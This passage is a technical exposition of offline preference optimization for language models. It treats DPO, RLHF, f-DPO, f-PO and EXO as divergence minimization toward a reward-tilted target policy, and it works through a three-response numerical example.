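# Preference optimization as f-divergence minimization toward the reward-tilted optimal policy

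## Preference pairs, the target policy and f-divergences

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training makes responses like the winner more probable. In the offline version, the developer collects all the comparisons in advance, and the model writes no new responses during training. One family of offline methods treats the task as matching a known distribution over responses, the one that best balances reward against distance from the starting model. An f-divergence measures how far the model is from that distribution. There are infinitely many f-divergences, and each gives its own training loss.

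Every f-divergence is zero when the model matches the target policy exactly, but f-divergences differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of mismatch. A model trained on finite data never matches the target exactly, so the choice of divergence can affect how the model behaves.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each response y a probability π(y|x). This distribution is called a policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to collect preference data. A model already fine-tuned on good answers produces two responses to each prompt, human labelers choose one, and the dataset records the triple (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. These judgments are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

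To learn from the records one needs an assumption about how they arise. The common choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x,y), and the chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their rewards:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

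Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, and p is the win probability. Equal rewards give even odds. A reward gap of 1 gives p = 0.731, and a gap of 2 gives p = 0.881. The model therefore accounts for labelers who contradict each other, since even at a gap of 2 the better response loses roughly one comparison in eight.

The win probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If every response to a prompt gained ten points of reward, no win probability would change, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift.

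### The target policy

Simply maximizing reward is risky, because in practice the reward is itself a model fitted to limited data. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts:

maximize E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

π_θ is the policy in training. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the responses.

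If π_θ may be any distribution at all, the best policy has a closed form. Write the penalty as an average under π_θ and divide the whole objective by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of

E_{π_θ}[log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β] = E_{π_θ}[log(π_θ / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, the normalizing constant Z(x), repairs that and defines the target policy:

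Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The original objective now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π*). The first term does not depend on π_θ, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π_θ = π*, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward, then rescaled.

A prompt with only three possible responses makes this concrete, and the same numbers will serve throughout. Take β = 1.

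| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

Z is the sum of the fourth column, 2.793. The win probability is 0.731 for B over A and for C over B, and 0.881 for C over A. Under the objective, π* scores log Z = 1.027. The reference model has no penalty, so it scores its average reward, 0.7. A policy that always gives the best answer, C, has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 5 = 1.609, so at this β it scores 0.391, which is worse than the reference model without any training.

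Lowering β quickly concentrates the target on response C. At β = 0.5 the target is about (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), and at β = 0.1 C has more than 99.99% of the probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses that differences in reward that look modest become exponential differences in probability. It also notes that equal rewards leave the reference model's preferences intact. If B and C had the same reward, B would stay one and a half times as probable as C at every β.

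Z is quick to compute for three responses, but for a language model the sum has one term for every text the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a probability and a reward. Sampling from π_ref can give an estimate of Z, but Rafailov and colleagues consider even that computationally demanding, and when β is small the sum may depend mostly on rare, high-reward responses that a modest sample misses. The ratio π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) is much easier to compute because Z cancels, leaving the ratio under π_ref times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

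### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, exploits that cancellation. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of rewards, so β log Z(x) drops out of it:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

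Now put the trainable policy π_θ where π* stands and call the right-hand side the margin, Δ. The model win probability is q = σ(Δ), the chance that the trained policy implies for the recorded winner. Choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely means minimizing

L_DPO = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)}[log σ(Δ)]

Each pair needs four log-probabilities, for the winner and the loser under π_θ and under π_ref. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. At the start π_θ = π_ref, so every margin is 0, every q is 0.5 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If training reached π* in the example, the margin of C over A would be log(0.529/0.2) − log(0.179/0.5) = 2, which is the reward gap, and q would equal the true 0.881. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight β(1 − q), so the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight.

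Writing the reward in terms of a policy loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function equals β log(π/π_ref) for exactly one policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry data cannot determine that constant, however the reward is written.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) objects that the step from π* to π_θ is valid only at the optimum, which a policy early in training has not reached. This objection is too strong, because DPO fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, with the reward written in terms of the policy, and maximum likelihood does not require the current guess to be right. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes a narrower and more convincing objection that the network may be unable to represent π* at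 all, in which case the choice of loss determines which policy training produces.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that β has two roles. In the objective, it weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in the loss, it converts log-ratios into preference odds. The two coefficients are equal only because the usual derivation sets the noise scale s to 1 by convention, where the win probability is σ(gap/s). If labelers are noisier, so that s is above 1, the coefficient in the loss should be the KL coefficient divided by s, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows.

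### f-divergences and their generators

KL is one member of a large class that statisticians have studied since the 1960s. Take a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0, the generator. The f-divergence between distributions P and Q is

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)]

An f-divergence cannot be negative. The ratio P/Q averages to 1 under Q, and for a convex f the average of f is at least f of the average, which is f(1) = 0. If f is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when P = Q. Adding any multiple of u − 1 to the generator f does not change the divergence, because that term averages to zero under Q.

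For preference optimization, Han and colleagues make the trained policy the first argument of the divergence and the target the second, so u = π_θ/π* and the average is taken over the target. The table gives the generators they list, with one correction. The last column gives the value of each divergence in the three-response example before training, when π_θ = π_ref.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | What it computes | Value at π_ref |
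|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log u | KL(π*‖π_θ) | 0.323 |
| Reverse KL | u log u | KL(π_θ‖π*) | 0.327 |
| Alpha (α not 0 or 1) | [u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α] / [α(α−1)] | tends to reverse KL as α → 0, to forward KL as α → 1 | 0.318 at α = ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | average KL from π_θ and from π* to their midpoint | 0.078 |
| Jeffrey | (u−1) log u | forward KL plus reverse KL | 0.650 |
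| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | Σ(√π_θ − √π*)² | 0.159 |

The correction adds a factor of ½ to the generator in the Jensen–Shannon row, which Han and colleagues omit. Without it, the generator gives twice the divergence they list beside it. The minimizing policy is the same, but every gradient doubles, which matters when comparing losses at a fixed learning rate.

Most of the spread in the last column also comes from scale. Close to the target, every smooth f-divergence is approximately the same quadratic function of the mismatch, multiplied by the curvature f″(1). From top to bottom, the curvatures are 1, 1, 1, ¼, 2 and ½. Dividing each value by its curvature puts all six between 0.31 and 0.33. The generators differ substantially beyond scale only when the policy is far from the target, especially when it gives almost no probability to something the target favors, or the reverse.

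### Naming the two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric, and the names of its two directions cause confusion in this literature. Forward KL means KL(π*‖π_θ), with the average taken under the target policy. Reverse KL means KL(π_θ‖π*), with the average taken under the trained policy.

Ji and colleagues use the words in this sense. In their account, DPO, viewed as distribution matching, minimizes forward KL, and their own method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), minimizes reverse KL. In *f-PO*, Han and colleagues call DPO "reverse KL" and EXO "forward KL", though the mathematics is the same. They took the names from a general table in which KL(P‖Q) is plain KL and KL(Q‖P) is its reverse, then set P to the trained policy, where most authors would put the target. They acknowledge the unconventional order in a footnote. Anyone reading *f-PO* alongside the definitions above has to swap the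 two names, including in its statements about which KL a given α approaches.

Both papers also use "reverse KL" for a third quantity, the penalty KL(π_θ‖π_ref) in the original objective. This penalty measures how far the policy is from its starting point, so calling it "KL to the reference model" is safer.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

When a single bell curve has to approximate a target distribution with two separate peaks, no fit is exact, and the best fit depends on the divergence. Under reverse KL, the curve covers one peak and misses the other. Under forward KL, it stretches across both, and its own peak may fall between them, where the target has hardly any probability. The example comes from Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, a paper on approximate statistical inference. The first behavior is called mode-seeking because the approximation concentrates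 on part of what the target favors and drops the rest. The second is called mode-covering because the approximation keeps probability wherever the target has some, even if a good deal also falls where the target has little. Ji and colleagues call the second behavior mean-seeking, which emphasizes the probability that falls in those unlikely places.

The difference arises because forward KL averages over π* and reverse KL averages over π_θ. In forward KL each response contributes π* log(π*/π_θ), which grows without limit as π_θ approaches zero on a response that the target can produce. In reverse KL it contributes π_θ log(π_θ/π*), which vanishes along with π_θ. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, describes this contrast and concludes that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to one mode without penalty. This is too strong, because the probability taken from one response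 must go to others. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers C has infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of 0.637, almost twice the untrained model's value. Dropping only A and sharing its probability between B and C in proportion gives a reverse KL of 0.197, while forward KL is still infinite. The Jeffrey divergence is also infinite in both cases because it includes forward KL. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger stay finite, at 0.200 and 0.545 for the policy that always answers C.

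*TMPO* also shows that if the forward KL divergence is below δ, no single probability is off by more than √(δ/2), and it calls this a diversity guarantee. The bound is correct, but it follows from Pinsker's inequality, so it also holds for reverse KL. Unlike reverse KL, forward KL has an unbounded penalty for leaving out something the target includes.

Minka gives a small case where one can see the price of each behavior exactly. Two binary variables always agree, being both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4, and the approximation must treat them as independent. Forward KL reproduces the frequencies of each variable correctly but puts 3/8 of the probability on combinations that never occur. Reverse KL avoids the impossible combinations entirely by always answering "both 1", and so loses a quarter of the truth. Minka's verdict is that "none of the approximations is inherently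 superior" and that the choice depends on which properties one wants to preserve. An α between 0 and 1 gives a blend, which tries to represent several modes but ignores those far from the main mass. (Minka's α is the same as the one in the table.)

Ji and colleagues prefer reverse KL for generating text because users see samples from the policy, and samples from between the modes may be bad. Their argument assumes that the policy cannot match π* exactly, and they cite a complexity-theory result that models generating one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form π_ref · exp(r/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how reverse KL can go wrong under this limitation when every response is either valid or invalid. A model can easily learn to produce one valid response by favoring one token at each step, but spreading probability over all valid responses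 in the right proportions requires it to coordinate its choices at every branching point. When β is small, the gain from validity outweighs closeness to the reference model, and minimizing reverse KL drives the policy toward a single valid response. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and illustrates it with a toy model.

A narrow policy is therefore weak evidence about which divergence produced it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the target may already be narrow, as it is in the example at β = 0.1. A policy that matched this target perfectly would answer C almost every time, whether it was trained under forward or reverse KL.

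## Divergence from the target and divergence from the reference model

Preference optimization can use an f-divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from the target policy π*, or to replace the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model π_ref. Researchers present both changes as generalizations of DPO, but only a new penalty changes which policy is best, because any reasonable distance to π* is zero at π* and nowhere else.

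### RLHF as reverse KL minimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older alternative to DPO. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, lets the policy write responses, and adjusts the policy to raise the same objective that defines π*, the average reward minus β KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Call this objective J(π_θ). By the derivation of the target policy above,

J(π_θ) = −β KL(π_θ‖π*) + β log Z

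The equality holds for every policy, so an exact gradient step on J is also a gradient step on reverse KL to the target. For the untrained model in the three-response example, the formula gives 1.027 − 0.327 = 0.700, which is the model's average reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the divergence from the target, KL(π_θ‖π*), is different from the divergence that J penalizes, KL(π_θ‖π_ref). In successful training, the first falls while the second rises. In the example, KL(π_θ‖π*) falls from 0.327 to 0 and KL(π_θ‖π_ref) rises from 0 to 0.323.

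In the Bayesian reading, π_ref is a prior over responses, exp(r/β) is evidence, and π* is the posterior. Rejection sampling can draw from this posterior. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves π* unchanged and makes exp(r) a valid probability of keeping a response drawn from π_ref. A is then kept with probability 0.135, B with probability 0.368, and C always. About 38% of the draws are kept, and A, B and C make up 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 of them, the same shares as in π*. RLHF trains a network to produce this distribution directly, without discarding draws.

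This reading also explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues published the equivalence two years before Ji and colleagues described it as underexplored. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and traces it to still earlier work that treats control problems as probabilistic inference.

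Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target and approximating it are separate decisions, and that either can go wrong on its own. A developer may choose a target that doesn't reflect what people want, or choose a good one but train a policy that doesn't approximate it well.

### Distributional policy gradients and f-DPG

One line of research had already separated these decisions by starting from an explicit target. Parshakova and colleagues introduced distributional policy gradients (DPG) in 2019, and Khalifa and colleagues applied them to controlled text generation in 2021. To stop a model from cursing, this approach would use the reference model conditioned on the absence of curse words as the target, then train a policy toward it by minimizing forward KL. A target can also impose requirements on the whole distribution that can't be expressed directly as a fixed score for individual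 texts, such as that female pronouns outnumber male ones in half of all generated biographies.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended DPG to any f-divergence and any target whose probabilities one can compute up to a constant. Their method, f-DPG, rests on a short calculation. Write the divergence from a target p as Σ p · f(π_θ/p). Differentiating each term gives f′(π_θ/p)∇π_θ, and since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ,

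∇D_f(π_θ‖p) = E_{y∼π_θ}[f′(π_θ(y)/p(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(π_θ/p) in place of the reward. For reverse KL with p = π*, this pseudo-reward is r/β − log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant, so f-DPG reproduces RLHF. For forward KL, it is p/π_θ. Before training in the running example, forward KL gives A, B and C pseudo-rewards of 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, and reverse KL gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, up to a constant. The two differ more at the extremes, where forward KL gives a very large reward to a response that is likely under the target but very unlikely under the policy, and reverse KL gives a very large penalty to a response that is likely under the policy but very unlikely under the target.

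The gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, so every update needs new responses, each scored under the target. Z drops out as a constant under reverse KL and only rescales the gradient under forward KL, but it changes the relative pseudo-rewards under Jensen–Shannon. Go and colleagues estimate Z from the same samples and pool the estimates during training.

They compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. In one task the target was π* for a sentiment reward at β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text, and of the four divergences it reduced only reverse KL. When the task was to include a given word, training with forward KL ended farther from the target than training with the other divergences,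 even as measured by forward KL. They attribute this to noise from the pseudo-reward p/π_θ, which varied greatly from sample to sample.

In a further experiment, Go and colleagues chose a target that was itself a model with the same architecture as the policy, so the policy could match it exactly. Forward KL training still lagged, again with highly variable pseudo-rewards. Reverse KL training lost diversity early, then recovered it. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain all the differences between divergences, and some come from the difficulty of optimizing with samples.

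*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) continues this line of work, training models to reason by approximating an explicit target under alpha-divergences. Its convention for α is the reverse of the one in the table of generators above, so α = 0 in that paper gives forward KL.

### f-DPO and the penalty toward the reference model

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, wanted a choice of divergence without the sampling, the separate reward model or the estimate of Z. Their method, f-DPO, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, as DPO does. It keeps the reward term of the RLHF objective and replaces the penalty:

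maximize E_π[r(x,y)] − β D_f(π‖π_ref)

The solution must be a probability distribution. A multiplier λ enforces that the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 keeps each of them from going negative. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − λ + μ(y) = 0

μ(y) can be positive only where π(y|x) is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues require that π_ref give every response some probability and that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero. For the divergences they admit, f′ falls without limit as π/π_ref approaches zero. Removing the last bit of a response's probability would then cost more than any reward could repay, so every response keeps some probability and every μ(y) is zero. The optimum is

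π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r = β f′(π_f/π_ref) + λ. Since λ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula, just as β log Z does in DPO. Replacing π_f with the trainable policy gives the loss

L = −E[log σ(β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

If f(u) = u log u, then f′(u) = log u + 1 and the loss is the DPO loss. If f(u) = −log u, the penalty is KL(π_ref‖π), f′(u) = −1/u, and the loss compares inverse ratios instead of log ratios.

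λ has to sit inside the inverse function. Wang and colleagues first write the solution with a normalizing constant in front, as π_ref · (f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z, and look for a way to remove Z. That expression is the true optimum only for the usual KL penalty. Adding the same amount to every reward should leave the best policy unchanged, but with other generators it changes this formula's answer. For the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) in the running example, the formula would divide by A's reward of zero.

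The conditions on f exclude total variation and chi-squared. The derivative for total variation takes only two values, so it has no inverse. For chi-squared, f(u) = (u − 1)² and f′(0) = −2, which is finite, so the optimal policy can assign zero probability to poor responses. In the example, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 is (0, 0.36, 0.64). The multiplier μ is then positive for A, and a loss that ignored it would put the reward gap between C and A at 1.6 instead of 2. χPO, a later method, avoids this problem by adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty. f-DPG does not have these restrictions because it does not invert f′, and Go and colleagues used it to train with total variation.

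### How the penalty moves the optimum

For the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) at β = 1, the optimal policy gives each response the probability π_ref/(λ − r). The three probabilities sum to one when λ = 2.353. The table compares this optimum with those for other penalties, using the same rewards and β.

| Penalty toward π_ref | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), as in RLHF and DPO | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
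| Alpha, α = ½ | 0.195 | 0.248 | 0.556 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| Jensen–Shannon, with Wang and colleagues' generator | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.813 |

Only the first row is π*. The other rows are the policies f-DPO would converge to under the other penalties, given unlimited pairs and a perfect fit, and they would reproduce every win probability exactly. In the third row, for example, the quantity inside σ for C over A is 0.5/0.212 − 0.2/0.566 = 2, so the implied win probability is the true 0.881. All four policies are consistent with the same preference data because each penalty converts probabilities into rewards differently.

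The first three rows are fairly close at β = 1 but separate as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, π* gives A a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the optimum under the penalty KL(π_ref‖π) gives it 2.5%. Under the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases. Under KL(π_ref‖π), it falls only in inverse proportion to λ − r. Some of the diversity associated with this penalty is therefore a property of the optimum and does not depend on how training falls short of it.

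The Jensen–Shannon row differs mainly because of scale. Wang and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, list the generator without the factor of ½. This omission matters more in a penalty, where multiplying f by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it and so changes the best policy. Restoring the factor would raise C's share at β = 1 from 81% to 95%. Doubling β with the listed generator makes the penalty as steep near π_ref as the others in the table and moves the optimum to (0.187, 0.244, 0.569), close to the alpha and KL(π_ref‖π) rows. An experiment that changes f while holding β fixed can therefore change the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

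### What stays fixed when the target does

The *f-PO* method of Han and colleagues changes the divergence from the target and keeps the usual KL penalty in the definition of π*. They prove that with unlimited model capacity and perfect optimization, every strictly convex generator leads to π*. The proof applies to the exact divergence, so a loss that estimates it from a few responses, or from a single preference comparison, needs a separate argument.

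Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, classify earlier methods by whether they preserve the original optimum, and report that f-DPO does not. This is correct if the goal is π*, but f-DPO is designed for a different goal. A developer who thinks π* is too concentrated has a reason to change the penalty for diverging from the reference model, while one who is content with π* but whose trained policy lands far from it has a reason to change how distance from the target is measured.

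When the target π* is fixed, the choice of divergence matters only because training does not fully reach it. The network may be unable to represent π*, in which case different divergences lead to different approximations. There may be too little data to determine π*, in which case each loss weights the sampling noise differently. The optimizer may also stop early or follow noisy gradients, as in Go and colleagues' experiment with a target that the policy could represent exactly.

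DPO's loss is −log σ(Δ), where the margin Δ is built from log-ratios. f-DPO changes the expression inside σ and keeps the negative logarithm, while *f-PO* keeps Δ and changes the function outside σ. A developer can do both, first choosing a penalty to define the target and then a divergence to approach it.

### Why DPO has two names

Wang and colleagues call DPO the reverse KL case, while Ji and colleagues call it forward KL. Both are right because they describe different parts of the method. Wang and colleagues classify methods by the penalty toward π_ref. DPO assumes the penalty KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is usually called reverse KL because it is averaged over the trained policy.

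Ji and colleagues classify methods by how the loss compares the policy with the target policy π*. Suppose the first of two responses wins with true probability p, and the policy implies probability q. The expected DPO loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), which equals the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the implied ones plus a constant. The average is taken over the data, so the direction is forward. Ji and colleagues also extend DPO to many responses per prompt, using reward-based probabilities instead of hard labels, and show that its gradient approaches that of forward KL to the target as the number of responses grows. Every version of f-DPO uses the same outer form, even with the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), so all of them compare the probabilities in the forward direction.

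RLHF and DPO therefore have the same penalty and the same target but approach the target by opposite KL divergences.

### Alignment as distribution learning

All of these methods derive the target from a reward and a penalty. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody has justified this starting point. Existing proofs show that RLHF converges to the optimum of its own objective, which the paper calls a tautology. The paper also describes a dilemma in choosing β. A regularizer should normally fade as data accumulate, but if β goes to zero, the policy collapses onto the top-scoring response. If β stays fixed, the policy remains biased toward the reference model however much data there is.

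The paper instead assumes that an ideal language model exists and that preferences reveal it. Write π° for the ideal model, to keep it apart from π*. For some γ > 0, response a beats response b with probability

π°(a|x)^γ / [π°(a|x)^γ + π°(b|x)^γ]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with γ log π° as the reward, so π° is proportional to exp(r/γ) and does not depend on the reference model. In the running example with γ = 1, π° is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), the same as π* would be if π_ref were uniform.

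Three training objectives follow from the assumption. Preference maximum likelihood minimizes −log σ(γ log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)]). It resembles DPO without the reference probabilities inside σ. Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to match that model's estimated odds for each pair instead of the recorded winner. The reverse KL objective also starts from a fitted reward model r̂, and minimizes

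−E_π[r̂(x,y)] − γH(π) + β KL(π‖π_ref)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. This is the RLHF objective with an extra reward for entropy. If the policy can be any distribution, the minimizer is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(r̂/(β+γ)). It is π* at γ = 0 and the estimated ideal model at β = 0. The penalty can therefore fade as data accumulate without making the policy collapse, which resolves the dilemma. In practice the paper adds a KL penalty toward the reference model to the other two objectives as well.

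The guarantees concern forward KL from the ideal model to the trained policy π̂, averaged over prompts, with no penalty (β = 0). With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, up to constants, KL(π°‖π̂) is at most

(C_Π/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n for maximum likelihood and distillation

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_R/γ²) · ln(|R|/δ)/n for the reverse KL objective

Π is the set of candidate policies and R is the set of candidate reward models. The coefficients C_Π and C_R measure how well errors on the responses in the data reveal errors on the responses the ideal model would give. All three errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. The reverse KL bound is tighter when the reward models form a smaller and better-covered class than the policies, and the paper offers this as an explanation for why RLHF often outperforms DPO.

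The theorems assume that Π is finite and contains π°, so an exact match is possible and the objectives differ only in how much data they need. They also assume that every log-probability is within a fixed distance R of its average over the data-generating model, and the hidden constants can grow exponentially with R. For that range to cover every possible text of 100 tokens, R must be in the hundreds, which makes the numerical bounds too loose to be useful in practice. The preference assumption is also demanding, because it requires two answers that people like equally to be equally probable under the ideal model, even if one is a single word and the other a page long.

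The experiments show modest gains. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. Maximum likelihood won 59.0% of these comparisons and DPO won 55.6%, while the reverse KL objective won 84.0% and RLHF won 82.0%. Distillation won 83.9%, nearly the same as the reverse KL objective, even though its basic bound is the same as maximum likelihood's. This suggests that the fitted reward model mattered more here than the direction of the divergence.

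## Estimating the divergence from sampled responses and from pairs

An f-divergence from the target policy is a sum over every response a model could write, and the target's probabilities contain the unknown constant Z. A developer has only a few responses to each prompt, usually two. Ji and colleagues devised an estimate for such data when they introduced EXO, and Han and colleagues extended it from reverse KL to any generator f. The estimate approaches the true divergence as the number of responses grows. With two responses it can differ greatly from the true divergence, although under ideal conditions the target policy still minimizes it.

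### The tempered policy

The first step moves β from the reward to the policy. Han and colleagues define two new distributions,

π̂_θ ∝ π_θ^β · π_ref^(1−β)

π̂* ∝ π_ref · exp(r)

and minimize D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*) in place of D_f(π_θ‖π*). The first distribution, the tempered policy, is a weighted geometric average of the trained policy and the reference model. It equals π̂* when π_θ^β is proportional to π_ref^β · exp(r). Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives π_θ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), which is the target policy, so the optimum is unchanged.

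This form is useful because log(π̂_θ/π_ref) equals g(y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] up to a constant, and the difference in g between two responses is the DPO margin Δ. Ji and colleagues allow any split β = β_π·β_r, where β_π is the exponent on the policy and β_r divides the reward. RLHF corresponds to β_π = 1, while DPO and the definitions above correspond to β_r = 1.

Tempering changes the distance from the target when the policy is not at the optimum. For the untrained model in the three-response example, with β = 0.1, KL(π_θ‖π*) is 11.39, while KL(π̂_θ‖π̂*) is 0.327. The second number is the same for every β, because the tempered policy starts at π_ref and π̂* does not contain β. The statement that such a loss minimizes a divergence between π_θ and π* is therefore literally true only when β_π = 1. The calculations below use β = 1, where the two versions coincide.

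### From all responses to K responses

The divergence is an average over π̂*, which nobody can easily sample from. Importance sampling turns it into an average over the reference model by reweighting each response. Let

a(y) = π̂*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y))/Z_r

b(y) = π̂_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(g(y))/Z_g

where Z_r and Z_g are the averages of exp(r) and exp(g) under π_ref. Then

D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*) = E_{y∼π_ref}[a(y) · f(b(y)/a(y))]

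This is still exact. Before training, b is 1 for every response in the example, and a is 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645 for A, B and C. For reverse KL, the expression reduces to the average of −log a under π_ref, which is 0.327, as expected.

The approximation comes next. Draw K responses y₁, …, y_K independently from π_ref and replace both normalizing constants by averages over those responses. Define

w_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j)

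v_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j)

The estimate of a(y_i) is K·w_i and the estimate of b(y_i) is K·v_i. The factor K cancels inside f, and outside f it cancels the 1/K from averaging over the responses. What remains is

D̂_K = Σ_i w_i · f(v_i/w_i)

This is itself an f-divergence between two distributions over the K sampled responses. One gives each response a share according to its reward, and the other according to how much the policy has raised its probability. The formula in *f-PO* omits the sum over i, which Ji and colleagues include.

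Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive the same loss for the generator −log u by treating alignment as the task of identifying which of K responses came from the target, when the others came from the reference model. Given all the rewards, the probability that response i came from the target is w_i, which the model learns to predict. They prove that for any K above 1, a model of unlimited capacity that minimizes this loss reaches π*, provided the loss uses the exact Z. In practice, they also replace Z with the average over K responses.

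Estimating Z_g from the sample discards some information. At β = 1, Z_g is exactly 1, because π_θ/π_ref always averages to 1 under π_ref. When the sample estimate replaces Z_g, the loss depends only on differences in g among the sampled responses. Halving the policy's probability for all K responses and moving the freed probability to texts outside the sample therefore leaves D̂_K unchanged. Chen and colleagues attribute a familiar problem with DPO to this insensitivity: even the preferred responses become less probable during training. Their alternative, NCA, scores each response separately and constrains the absolute probabilities.

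### Consistent but biased

Ji and colleagues prove that, as K goes to infinity, the gradient of their loss equals the gradient of the reverse KL between the tempered distributions, for any policy parameters. Han and colleagues prove that the loss itself converges to D_f(π̂_θ‖π̂*) for any generator. Both proofs use the law of large numbers. The averages of exp(r) and exp(g) over the sample approach Z_r and Z_g, and the sum approaches the expectation.

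The theorems of Han et al. and Ji et al. establish consistency, meaning that the error vanishes as K grows. Han et al. call the loss "an unbiased optimizer" for the divergence, and the proof by Ji et al. uses "unbiased" for a limit, but an unbiased estimate would be right on average at every K, including K = 2. The sample average of exp(r) is unbiased, but a ratio or logarithm of sample averages generally is not.

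The bias is easy to see for reverse KL before training. All the v_i are then equal, and the estimate simplifies to

D̂_K = log[(1/K) Σ_i exp(r_i)] − (1/K) Σ_i r_i

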